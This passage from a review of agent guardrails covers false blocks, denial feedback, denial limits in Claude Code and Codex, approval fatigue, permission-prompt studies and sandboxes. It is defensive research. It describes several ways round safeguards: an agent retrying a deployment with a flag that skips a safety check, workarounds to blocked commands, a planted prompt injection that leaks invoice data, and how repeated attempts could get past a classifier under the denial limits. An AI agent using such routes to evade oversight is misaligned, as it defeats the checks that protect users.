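Feedback beat termination in all six comparisons, by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and raised attack success by at most 1.5 points. The paper's headline claim is that TS-Flow improves benign task completion by about 10% compared with having no guardrail. In the table, the six differences between TS-Flow and no guardrail average 6.8 points and range from almost nothing to 15.9.

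Some of the advantage over termination may be due to PromptGuard 2, a filter that the LlamaFirewall setup also ran and that reduced completion under attack on AgentDyn. Every task also included an attack, so many of the alarms were correct, and much of the gain probably came from steering the agent back to the user's task after a real attack rather than from rescuing falsely blocked calls. But TS-Guard's published accuracy and recall imply that it also flagged about 7.4% of the safe calls in a set of AgentDojo records.

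### Bare denials and denials with reasons

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding an explanation to a denial. Its guardrail checks each call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. One rule lets an agent exchange a customer's order only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange.

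Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. Each model attempted every task once without the guardrail, once with a guardrail that denied calls without explanation, and once with a guardrail whose denials included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
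|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran after the agent met the requirement | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | – | 30% | 22% |

The guardrail lowered completion by 3.8 points when it denied calls without giving reasons, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Giving reasons seemed to recover about half of that loss, but the 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). There is stronger evidence that agents respond better when given reasons. They repeated fewer blocked calls, and they recovered a larger share of denied actions (p = 0.02).

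Agents completed about three-quarters of tasks when they recovered from a denied action, whether or not they received reasons for the denial, and about 35% when they never recovered. Recovery may not explain the whole difference, because agents are more likely to recover on tasks they find easy.

Most of these denials were correct, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about false blocks. Of the 1,702 denials, 236 (14%) look like mistakes. In 164 of them, the call broke only rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and in the other 72, the software connecting the guardrail to the benchmark failed.

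Nearly all of the 164 came from a retail rule that let the agent modify each order only once. The guardrail also lowered completion most in retail, by 8.6 points after bare denials and 7.9 after denials with reasons. Airline and telecom completion rose by about 2.5 points with reasons. A likely explanation is that an agent can act on "ask the customer first" but can do nothing about a rule that forbids a second change, even if the rule is wrong.

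The same researchers also ran ToolSafe on these tasks, which contain no planted attacks. Agents completed 71.6% of the tasks with ToolSafe and 72.7% without a guardrail, so the gain that Mou and colleagues found under attack did not appear here.

### When an explanation can't help

On a second benchmark, DTap, Sankar and colleagues let the agent read records but not change them. Although the agent received a reason for every denial, its completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The reason might be that a booking needed approval, but nobody was available to approve it. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the rate stayed at about 75%.

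The guardrail also stopped calls whose effects it couldn't predict. Excluding the medical tasks, where a refused patient registration distorted the results, these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in runs with attacks and 15% in harmless runs. Almost half of all such calls were general shell commands, such as `make clean && make`. Telling the agent that the guardrail can't analyze shell commands helps only if another tool can do the job.

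However, calls with unpredictable effects were seldom the first obstacle. Agents completed 1,918 legitimate DTap tasks without the guardrail but failed them with it. In 67 of those tasks, the first block was for an unpredictable effect, and in 810 it was for a missing permission. Another 992 were medical tasks in which the agent couldn't register the patient.

A guardrail can also suggest a corrected call, as RoboSafe did in the household tests. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable under the policy. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes switched a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search on recorded denials, so they don't know how many tasks it would have saved.

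### Feedback on ordinary mistakes

Guardrails that give feedback can also correct merely mistaken calls. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 580 office and customer-service scenarios and put three checks in front of every tool call. The checks cover invalid arguments, necessary calls the agent has skipped, and redundant or irrelevant calls. They can pass the call, block it or return corrective feedback. The agent has two chances to revise before the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

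Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios without the checks. With them, it passed 30 of those (19.9%) but failed 2 of the 429 scenarios it had passed without them. Naik and colleagues report those 2 failures as a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

That rate is the share of scenarios in which a false alarm still caused a failure after the agent had a chance to recover. If a check wrongly rejected a call and the agent got it through on the second attempt, the scenario counted as a success, so the rate of false alarms per call could be much higher than 0.5%. With only two failures, the true share of failed scenarios could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

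The result is weak evidence about dangerous actions. A check that catches a missing customer number can return exact instructions for fixing the call, and the user wants the corrected version to run. A guardrail that blocks a suspected data leak can't return a correction like this.

### Blocks that cause more blocks

Returning control to the agent can fail if the guardrail keeps rejecting the right action. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) demonstrated this with a guardrail that blocked actions repeating a failed attempt, which was meant to stop agents from getting stuck in loops. The agent had to find a file after receiving a wrong path.

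Ziegler artificially made some of the agent's actions fail when the guardrail tightened its control. The guardrail recorded each failure as the agent's mistake and blocked the agent from retrying the action, even though retrying was sensible. The agent could use up its remaining steps on blocked attempts without reaching the file.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 40 of 48 runs succeeded without the artificial failures. At the highest failure setting, 16 succeeded, with an average of 7.6 blocks per run. Ziegler then had the guardrail suspend its checks more often when it had recently caused failures, and the number of successful runs rose to 36.

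The experiment shows how a guardrail could turn one temporary fault into a lost task, but not how often this happens, because Ziegler imposed the failures and told the guardrail which ones it had caused. Suspending checks is also a poor remedy when the guardrail is there for security, because an attacker who could provoke a few false blocks might be able to switch it off.

### The rules in Claude Code and Codex

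Both companies return denials to the agent with reasons and limit how many it can accumulate.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction after a denial | Find a safer path and don't try to get around the block | Don't seek the same outcome by a workaround; find a materially safer alternative or ask the user |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
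| At the limit | Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user | Codex ends the turn with a warning |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one message from the user. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, as in an automated overnight job, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process. A false block that recurs three times then does as much harm as immediate termination.

Independent false blocks would almost never trigger these limits. At auto mode's published rate of 0.4%, the classifier would have to screen 5,000 harmless calls, on average, to produce 20 false blocks. But false blocks may not be independent, because a retry resembles the call the classifier just rejected. If the agent tries twice more after a false block, and each retry has a 50% chance of another denial, a quarter of false blocks would reach the limit of three. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another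 path but gives no figure.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their snapshot of Codex use, the agent continues by a safer route after 4 of 7 denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3.

This recovery rate is far above the 9.1% in the customer-service test, but the two rates measure different things. Sankar and colleagues counted a recovery only if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action. OpenAI counted any acceptable solution, and a coding task often has several. OpenAI's figure also includes correct denials, so the recovery rate for false denials alone could be higher or lower.

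Codex users can overrule a denial with the `/approve` command, which lists up to 10 recent denials. According to OpenAI, approving a command from the list, such as `make clean && make`, allows one retry of that exact command and no similar ones. The reviewer is told that the user approved the retry but still checks it, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex treats a review that times out differently from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

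### Can feedback help an agent get around the guardrail?

An agent that knows why a guardrail blocked its call may look for another way to get the same result. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. In the build example, the agent could delete the old files with `rm` instead of `make clean`. That would be harmless here, but both companies' instructions forbid this kind of workaround. Compiling into a new folder would respect the guardrail's objection because it deletes nothing. The agent has to recognize the difference itself, though, and it may ignore the instructions.

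The available experiment, by Mou and colleagues, found the opposite effect. They gave the Qwen agent either TS-Guard's full analysis or only a safety rating. With the full analysis, 7.0% of ASB's indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 26.0% with the rating alone. The agent also completed more of the user's tasks with the full analysis, 58.1% compared with 52.5%. In these attacks, the agent was following text that an attacker had planted, and the analysis identified this. The experiment didn't test agents that try to finish the user's task by any means, and such agents may use an explanation quite differently.

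How much retrying helps an agent also depends on the guardrail. LeanGuard applies the same rules to every attempt, and no call it blocked on either benchmark ran. An agent that learns the rules still has to satisfy them, though it can exploit anything they fail to cover. A model-based guardrail can block a dangerous call once and mistakenly allow it on a later attempt. If it misses 17% of dangerous calls, as auto mode did in Anthropic's small sample, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

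The denial limits reduce this risk but don't remove it. Three denials in a row stop an agent that keeps trying the same thing. But in Codex any other review outcome resets that count, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with dangerous ones may have up to 10 attempts before the second limit applies. Claude Code's total limit is higher, at 20 denials. At a 17% miss rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a guardrail that blocks one version of an action will often block the next. Still, these total limits seem better suited to ending an unproductive session than to stopping a persistent attacker. OpenAI also monitors for agents that try to game the reviewer, but it doesn't publish how often this happens.

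### Time, tokens and half-finished work

A task that succeeds after three denials counts the same in a completion rate as one that succeeds immediately. Mou and colleagues report some of this extra effort. On AgentDojo, feedback increased the agent's input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 36% with GPT-4o and 89% with Qwen. The average number of steps fell from 6.4 to 3.8 with GPT-4o and from 5.7 to 4.8 with Qwen, which the researchers attribute to unguarded agents wasting steps on the attacker's goals. Ordinary work would have no such steps to save, so feedback might only add effort.

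Sankar and colleagues found that their guardrail checked 11,462 calls when it gave reasons for its denials and 12,273 when it didn't, so giving reasons may save some effort by preventing useless retries. But they don't report how long the agents took to recover. Naik and colleagues ran three checks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before every tool step, and they report accuracy but not the time or money the checks took.

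Completion rates also don't count partly finished work. An agent that stops at the last of ten steps scores the same as one that stops at the first, although the user may be able to finish the last step in a minute. Stopping partway can also leave things worse than before. If the agent had run `make clean` separately and the guardrail had then blocked `make`, ending the task would have left the user with no working build. An agent changing a flight does more harm if it stops after cancelling the old booking and before making the new one. None of these experiments measured the state of the user's files, orders or bookings after the agent stopped.

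## Asking the user instead of blocking

When a guardrail asks the user instead of blocking a call, a false alarm may take only a click to dismiss, as in the earlier build example. The user also has information that the guardrail lacks. For example, the request "fix this bug" leaves unclear whether the agent may restart a server along the way. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can settle some of these cases, because the request doesn't contain the answer. They cite experiments in which agents that could ask for clarification had up to 74% more success than agents that couldn't.

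However, each question interrupts someone. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that reviewers took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on a short conventional prompt. At that speed, 100 prompts take about 27 minutes, not counting the time needed to return to other work.

People who see many prompts may also stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. A confirmation prompt protects users only if they would reject a bad action, so the case for asking depends mostly on how well people review actions.

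### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were clicking through by reflex. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, which could come from different users or a different mix of prompts.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. In the earlier hypothetical, 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous. A user who caught all 10 and approved the rest would approve 99.9% of calls. Real users reject more than that, perhaps because they want the work done differently.

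Anthropic also compares prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they are willing to push back. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, an objection that a command to run the tests rarely raises. The 39% is therefore not a target for the rejection rate of commands, though the figure suggests that people engage more with a question about the direction of the work than with one about a single command.

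### A test with planted dangerous commands

Testing whether people notice dangerous permission prompts requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, so Anthropic planted one in each session of a study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

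The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between them is also informative:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking a person about every command the classifier allowed would have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, about 5%. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. Asking would have helped much more if people and the classifier had missed different kinds of danger.

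The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who reached 50 prompts could have been working faster or on different tasks than those who saw the command early, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random.

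Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had continued at that rate, they would have stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands overall, instead of 13.6%.

The study has other limits, most obviously that Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a folder would not have mattered to them. Developers might look harder at a command that threatens their own project, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say which way the setting biased the result. Anthropic also does not report a rate of wrong denials from this study for either the testers or the classifier.

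The tester study concerns what people do when prompts keep arriving during other work, which is how most users see them. These results don't show that a careful person reviews badly. Anthropic says in its March account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it doesn't replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Harm in flagged sessions

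Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database.

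Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison has a selection problem because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, and they could easily differ between the two modes. For example, if the pipeline flags a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, and auto mode blocked the attempt, that session adds to auto mode's count of flagged sessions without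 adding any harm.

Users also choose between manual review and auto mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and the Gusto engineer turns auto mode off for that work. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more work that could damage a production database, however good the review is. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random or at least compare sessions with similar work.

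### Prompts in reports of damaged files

Public reports of damage also show how review fails. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of these reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

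User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned off prompts or otherwise let the agent act without them. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. (Six reports had both problems.)

Only the 31 reports in which the user was asked are evidence that asking fails. In the others, nobody was asked, so we can't know how many users would have refused. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the collection, because people seldom file a report when they reject a bad command and nothing happens.

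Uninformative prompts weaken the argument that the user knows best. Users know what they want, but a prompt usually shows a command, and they may not know what it does. In one report, the prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe a project with a malicious dependency. The agent asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary build command that a developer would approve even after reading the prompt carefully. The dependency's script then reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers.

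Agents can also make approval prompts harder to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a long command that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. The longest command it wrote in their tests had 330 characters. Codex also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let the agent edit any file in place with that tool without asking.

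### Checking the work partway through

People push back more on plans than on commands, so asking them about larger pieces of work may be better than asking about every call. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied where to place such checks. Users are prompted to check whether the work is right so far, and the aim is to catch mistakes early rather than to stop dangerous actions.

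In an initial study, eight people supervised three commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the user's expected time. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j, the chance that all the work in between is correct is

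P(correct) = p(i+1) × p(i+2) × … × p(j)

where p(k) is the chance that the agent does step k correctly. If the work is correct, the user spends only the time needed to confirm it. If it isn't, the user also has to find the first error and correct it, and then wait for the agent to redo every step from there to j. The program weighs these times by their probabilities for each possible position of the next check, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total.

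For example, if an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step of a 30-step task right, it completes all 30 correctly only about 40% of the time. If it makes its first mistake at step 3, it has to redo 28 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only 8 if the user checks after step 10. But every check takes time even when nothing is wrong, so frequent checks make less sense as agents become more accurate.

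In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent in an online shop, an image editor and a cooking game. Each participant worked with intermediate checks placed by the model and with a single check at the end. The agent ran at a fixed speed and made preset errors, which the researchers had taken from failures of real agents. Intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

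The baseline was a single check at the end, not a prompt before every action. The result shows that adding a few well-placed checks can save time for users who would otherwise check only at the end. It is weaker evidence that developers can safely replace many prompts with a few checks, because a check after step 10 comes too late if step 3 deleted a database.

Time and preference also don't measure how well people judged the work. In the earlier sessions with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed an unexpected result in the cooking game but didn't find where it began, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. The model treats everything before a confirmed step as correct, so a missed error would disrupt the schedule. There is no corresponding figure for how often participants sent back correct work.

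### Letting users write rules in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide once for a whole category of actions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. In August 2026, they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the user's tasks and seven that went beyond them, which the paper calls overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

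Participants used one of three systems:

- One asked them about every action.
- Another had a model screen the actions first. It let 8 of the 18 run and asked the participant about the other 10.
- The last had them write four rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Asked about every action | Screened by a model | Rules written in advance |
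|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Writing rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but people who wrote them stopped less overreach. After adjustment, the share they stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from model screening was 14.5 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, because people had to write them.

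Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreaching actions. They approved 133 of the 199 they were asked about, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known this in advance.

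It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", which excludes some of the people most opposed to an action and so raises the approval rate. This explains at most part of the difference. Even if they had been asked about every overreaching action and had refused all the additional ones, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% for people who were asked about everything. Writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

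Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, at least 84% of the people in each group agreed. Nobody had asked for the call, but a user is free to accept a good suggestion. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, a participant with rules was prompted about an action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

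Few necessary actions were stopped. People who were asked about every action completed 94.1% of the necessary ones and refused the rest. With model screening, completion was 96.9%. In the group with rules, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 necessary actions (2.9%), and participants could refuse more when prompted. Among the first 94 eligible participants, all assigned at random, people with rules completed 3.8 percentage points more of the necessary actions than people who were asked every time (95% interval 0.0 to 7.6). Yan later recruited more people only for the group with rules, so this smaller comparison is less open to bias.

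### The same alarms with a block instead of a prompt

In the group with model screening, the model asked the participant about all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. If the system had blocked those 10 actions instead, it would have stopped every case of overreach but completed only eight of the necessary actions.

| What happens to the 10 actions | Overreach stopped | Necessary actions completed |
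|---|---|---|
| Ask the participant (observed) | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| Block (calculated) | 100% | 72.7% |

Asking the user recovered nearly all the necessary work but gave up almost half of the protection. That is probably a good exchange when the unwanted action is buying a $12 insurance policy, but probably not when it is uploading private data.

Asking the user turns most false alarms into short delays, but some still become false blocks. Participants received 132 prompts about the three necessary actions, and the completion rate implies that they refused about 15 of them, or 11%. A user may take a prompt as a warning or not understand why the action is needed.

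### Prompts that show where the data came from

Zhong and colleagues found that users often lacked the information to judge a command. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better permission prompt helps when the danger comes from earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, so the prompt looks harmless, but sending the file breaks the user's rule.

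The researchers built an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. For the invoices, the prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. It gives the reviewer links to the recorded events that support this, but no judgment on whether the action breaks the rule.

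Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmless and the rest were unsafe.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log of events | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
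| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

With more information, people refused more unsafe requests, but they also took longer and refused slightly more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, and the ledger's 7.9-point advantage after adjustment could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse), though reviewers decided about 5 seconds faster with the ledger. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, so a single sentence may be too short to explain such cases.

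These results favor the ledger partly because half of the requests were unsafe. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then for every 3,200 or so requests, the ledger would stop one more unsafe request than the short description would. People would also wrongly deny about 190 more harmless requests and spend roughly 15 more hours reviewing. The estimate of wrong denials is uncertain because it is based on 17 refusals with the ledger and 10 with the short description. Even so, a prompt that takes half a minute to read makes sense only if the system uses it rarely.

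Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that supplies the ledger's facts. In a separate set of 240 cases, it flagged 107 of the 120 violations and couldn't classify 6 others. Of the 120 harmless cases, it wrongly flagged 5 and couldn't classify 2. Blocking every action the monitor flagged or couldn't classify would stop 94% of the violations and 5.8% of the harmless actions. People using the ledger stopped 75.8% of the unsafe requests and 14.2% of the harmless ones.

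On these figures, blocking automatically would have made fewer errors of both kinds than asking. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, and the monitor had the large advantages of an explicit restriction from the user and a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed part of the record and kept blocking undecided cases, benign task completion fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person only about the undecided cases and showing what information is missing, but they didn't test this.

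### Why people catch more in some experiments

People's success at stopping bad actions ranged from 13.6% to 75.8% in these studies:

| Study and type of prompt | Share of bad requests | Bad requests people stopped | Legitimate requests people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
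| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The obvious explanation is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's study. They made up at least a third of the total in the other two experiments, while each of Anthropic's testers had one dangerous prompt to find among what could be dozens of safe ones. Someone who has just refused one request is likely to look closely at the next. Participants in the other two experiments also only had to review requests, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work.

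The studies differ in other ways, including who took part and how serious the actions were, so we can't conclude from the table that rarity caused the gap. But everyday use looks more like Anthropic's setting, where dangers are rare and the user is busy with something else. A prompt design that performs well when half the requests are bad needs testing with a realistic share of bad requests before a developer relies on it.

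### Using a sandbox to ask less often

A sandbox reduces prompts by letting many commands run without review. In the snapshot of Codex use described earlier, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed a decision.

Zhong and colleagues counted the approval prompts that several harnesses showed on the same 112 small tasks, each involving one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file. A scripted user approved everything and chose "don't ask again" whenever that option appeared. Codex used its sandbox by default, while Claude Code showed a prompt for most shell commands.

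| Harness | Prompts per task, inside the project | Prompts per task, outside the project | Prompts per task, all tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 75% |

The overall figures also include tasks that reached files through symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other locations. Codex asked less than half as often as Claude Code, and inside the project the whole difference came from prompts that the sandbox made unnecessary. Other differences between the two products may have contributed, because the comparison did not test one product with and without a sandbox. The results come from single file operations, so they are weak evidence about long tasks that install software or call outside services.

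Outside the project, the saving was much smaller. Codex tried each command in the sandbox first, and when the sandbox falsely blocked one, Codex asked the user for permission to rerun it without the sandbox. Because of these reruns, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code.

A sandbox that doesn't suit the work can therefore lead to prompts. Of the 290 reports of file misuse, 41 involved a poorly suited sandbox. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor, and repeated offers to run commands without protection led users to disable the sandbox altogether. Others were too loose and let the agent delete project files or leak secrets stored inside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the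 computer breaks the isolation.

The remaining prompts are also the hardest to judge. Zhong and colleagues built 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, running a code checker deleted source files. In all 11 tasks, Codex asked to run the command outside its sandbox. Its prompt showed the command but not the destructive effect, so the user had no good reason to refuse.

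The researchers' system, YoloFS, lets the agent run such commands on a provisional copy of the files. The agent sees what each command changed and can undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end. YoloFS asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading files outside the project, because nobody can undo the leak of a secret. With YoloFS, Claude Code prompted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9 and completed 99% of the tasks.

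That count doesn't include the final review, which also takes the user's time. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden effects, but accepted the changes as normal in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script had deleted the project's source folder, and the user would have had to spot the deletion in the list of changes before saving them. The tests used no human reviewers, so they don't show how often people would spot such damage.

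## Choosing between allowing, asking and blocking

Suppose a guardrail estimates that a call has a 2% chance of doing harm. Whether it should allow the call, ask the user or block it depends on how bad each mistake would be. That risk is acceptable if the call might overwrite a scratch file, but probably not if it might delete a production database. Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing, but its inputs are hard to get in practice.

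### A threshold for blocking

Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, H the cost of the harm and B the cost of a false block, all in the same unit, such as minutes of somebody's time. The expected costs are:

- Allow: p × H
- Block: (1 − p) × B

Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H)

If allowing a harmful call is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 1/101 probability of harm, or about 0.99%. The guardrail should therefore block even a call that is 98% likely to be harmless. A sensible policy will block some harmless calls, and a developer who tried to eliminate these false blocks would do more harm than the false blocks did.

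The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. With B at 1, it is 9.1% if H is 10 and 0.1% if H is 1,000. B depends largely on what the harness does after a block, so a harness that handles denials well can use a stricter guardrail. With H at 100, if the agent recovers with one retry, B might be 0.1, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. If a block ends an overnight job, B might be 10, and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

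The agent makes a similar choice when it decides which tools to call. *OverAct* (2026) derives a threshold for this from the penalty for calling an unnecessary tool and the penalty for omitting a needed one. If the penalty for omission seems much higher, the agent calls tools that are only marginally relevant, which increases the number of doubtful calls the guardrail has to check.

### Adding the option to ask

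Asking the user costs A, the price of an interruption, whether or not the call is harmful. If users approve a share m of the harmful calls they are asked about, the expected cost is

- Ask: A + p × m × H

Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds:

- Asking beats allowing when p > A / ((1 − m)H).
- Asking beats blocking when p < (B − A) / (mH + B).

The table uses invented values of B = 1, A = 0.1 and H = 100. Three of the values of m come from Anthropic's study, in which testers rejected 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Another comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which reports on a browser game with about 40,000 plays.

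| User | Harmful calls approved (m) | Asking is cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical careful user | 10% | 0.11% to 8.2% |
| Players of the browser game | about 33% | 0.15% to 2.6% |
| Testers early in a session | about 83% | 0.59% to 1.07% |
| Testers overall | 86.4% | 0.74% to 1.03% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | Never |

Asking is the best choice across a wide range of risks if the user is careful, but that range almost disappears with the average tester, so the guardrail should nearly always either allow or block. When H is much larger than B, asking can be worthwhile only if the share of harmful calls the user catches, 1 − m, exceeds A/B, which is about 10% in this example. If a false block is no worse than a prompt, asking is never better than blocking, however careful the user is.

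The formulas leave out harmless calls that the user wrongly rejects. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 8.3% of harmless requests after reading a short description. If each such refusal counts as much as a false block, the careful user's range narrows to between 0.20% and 7.5%, and asking is never the best option for the average tester.

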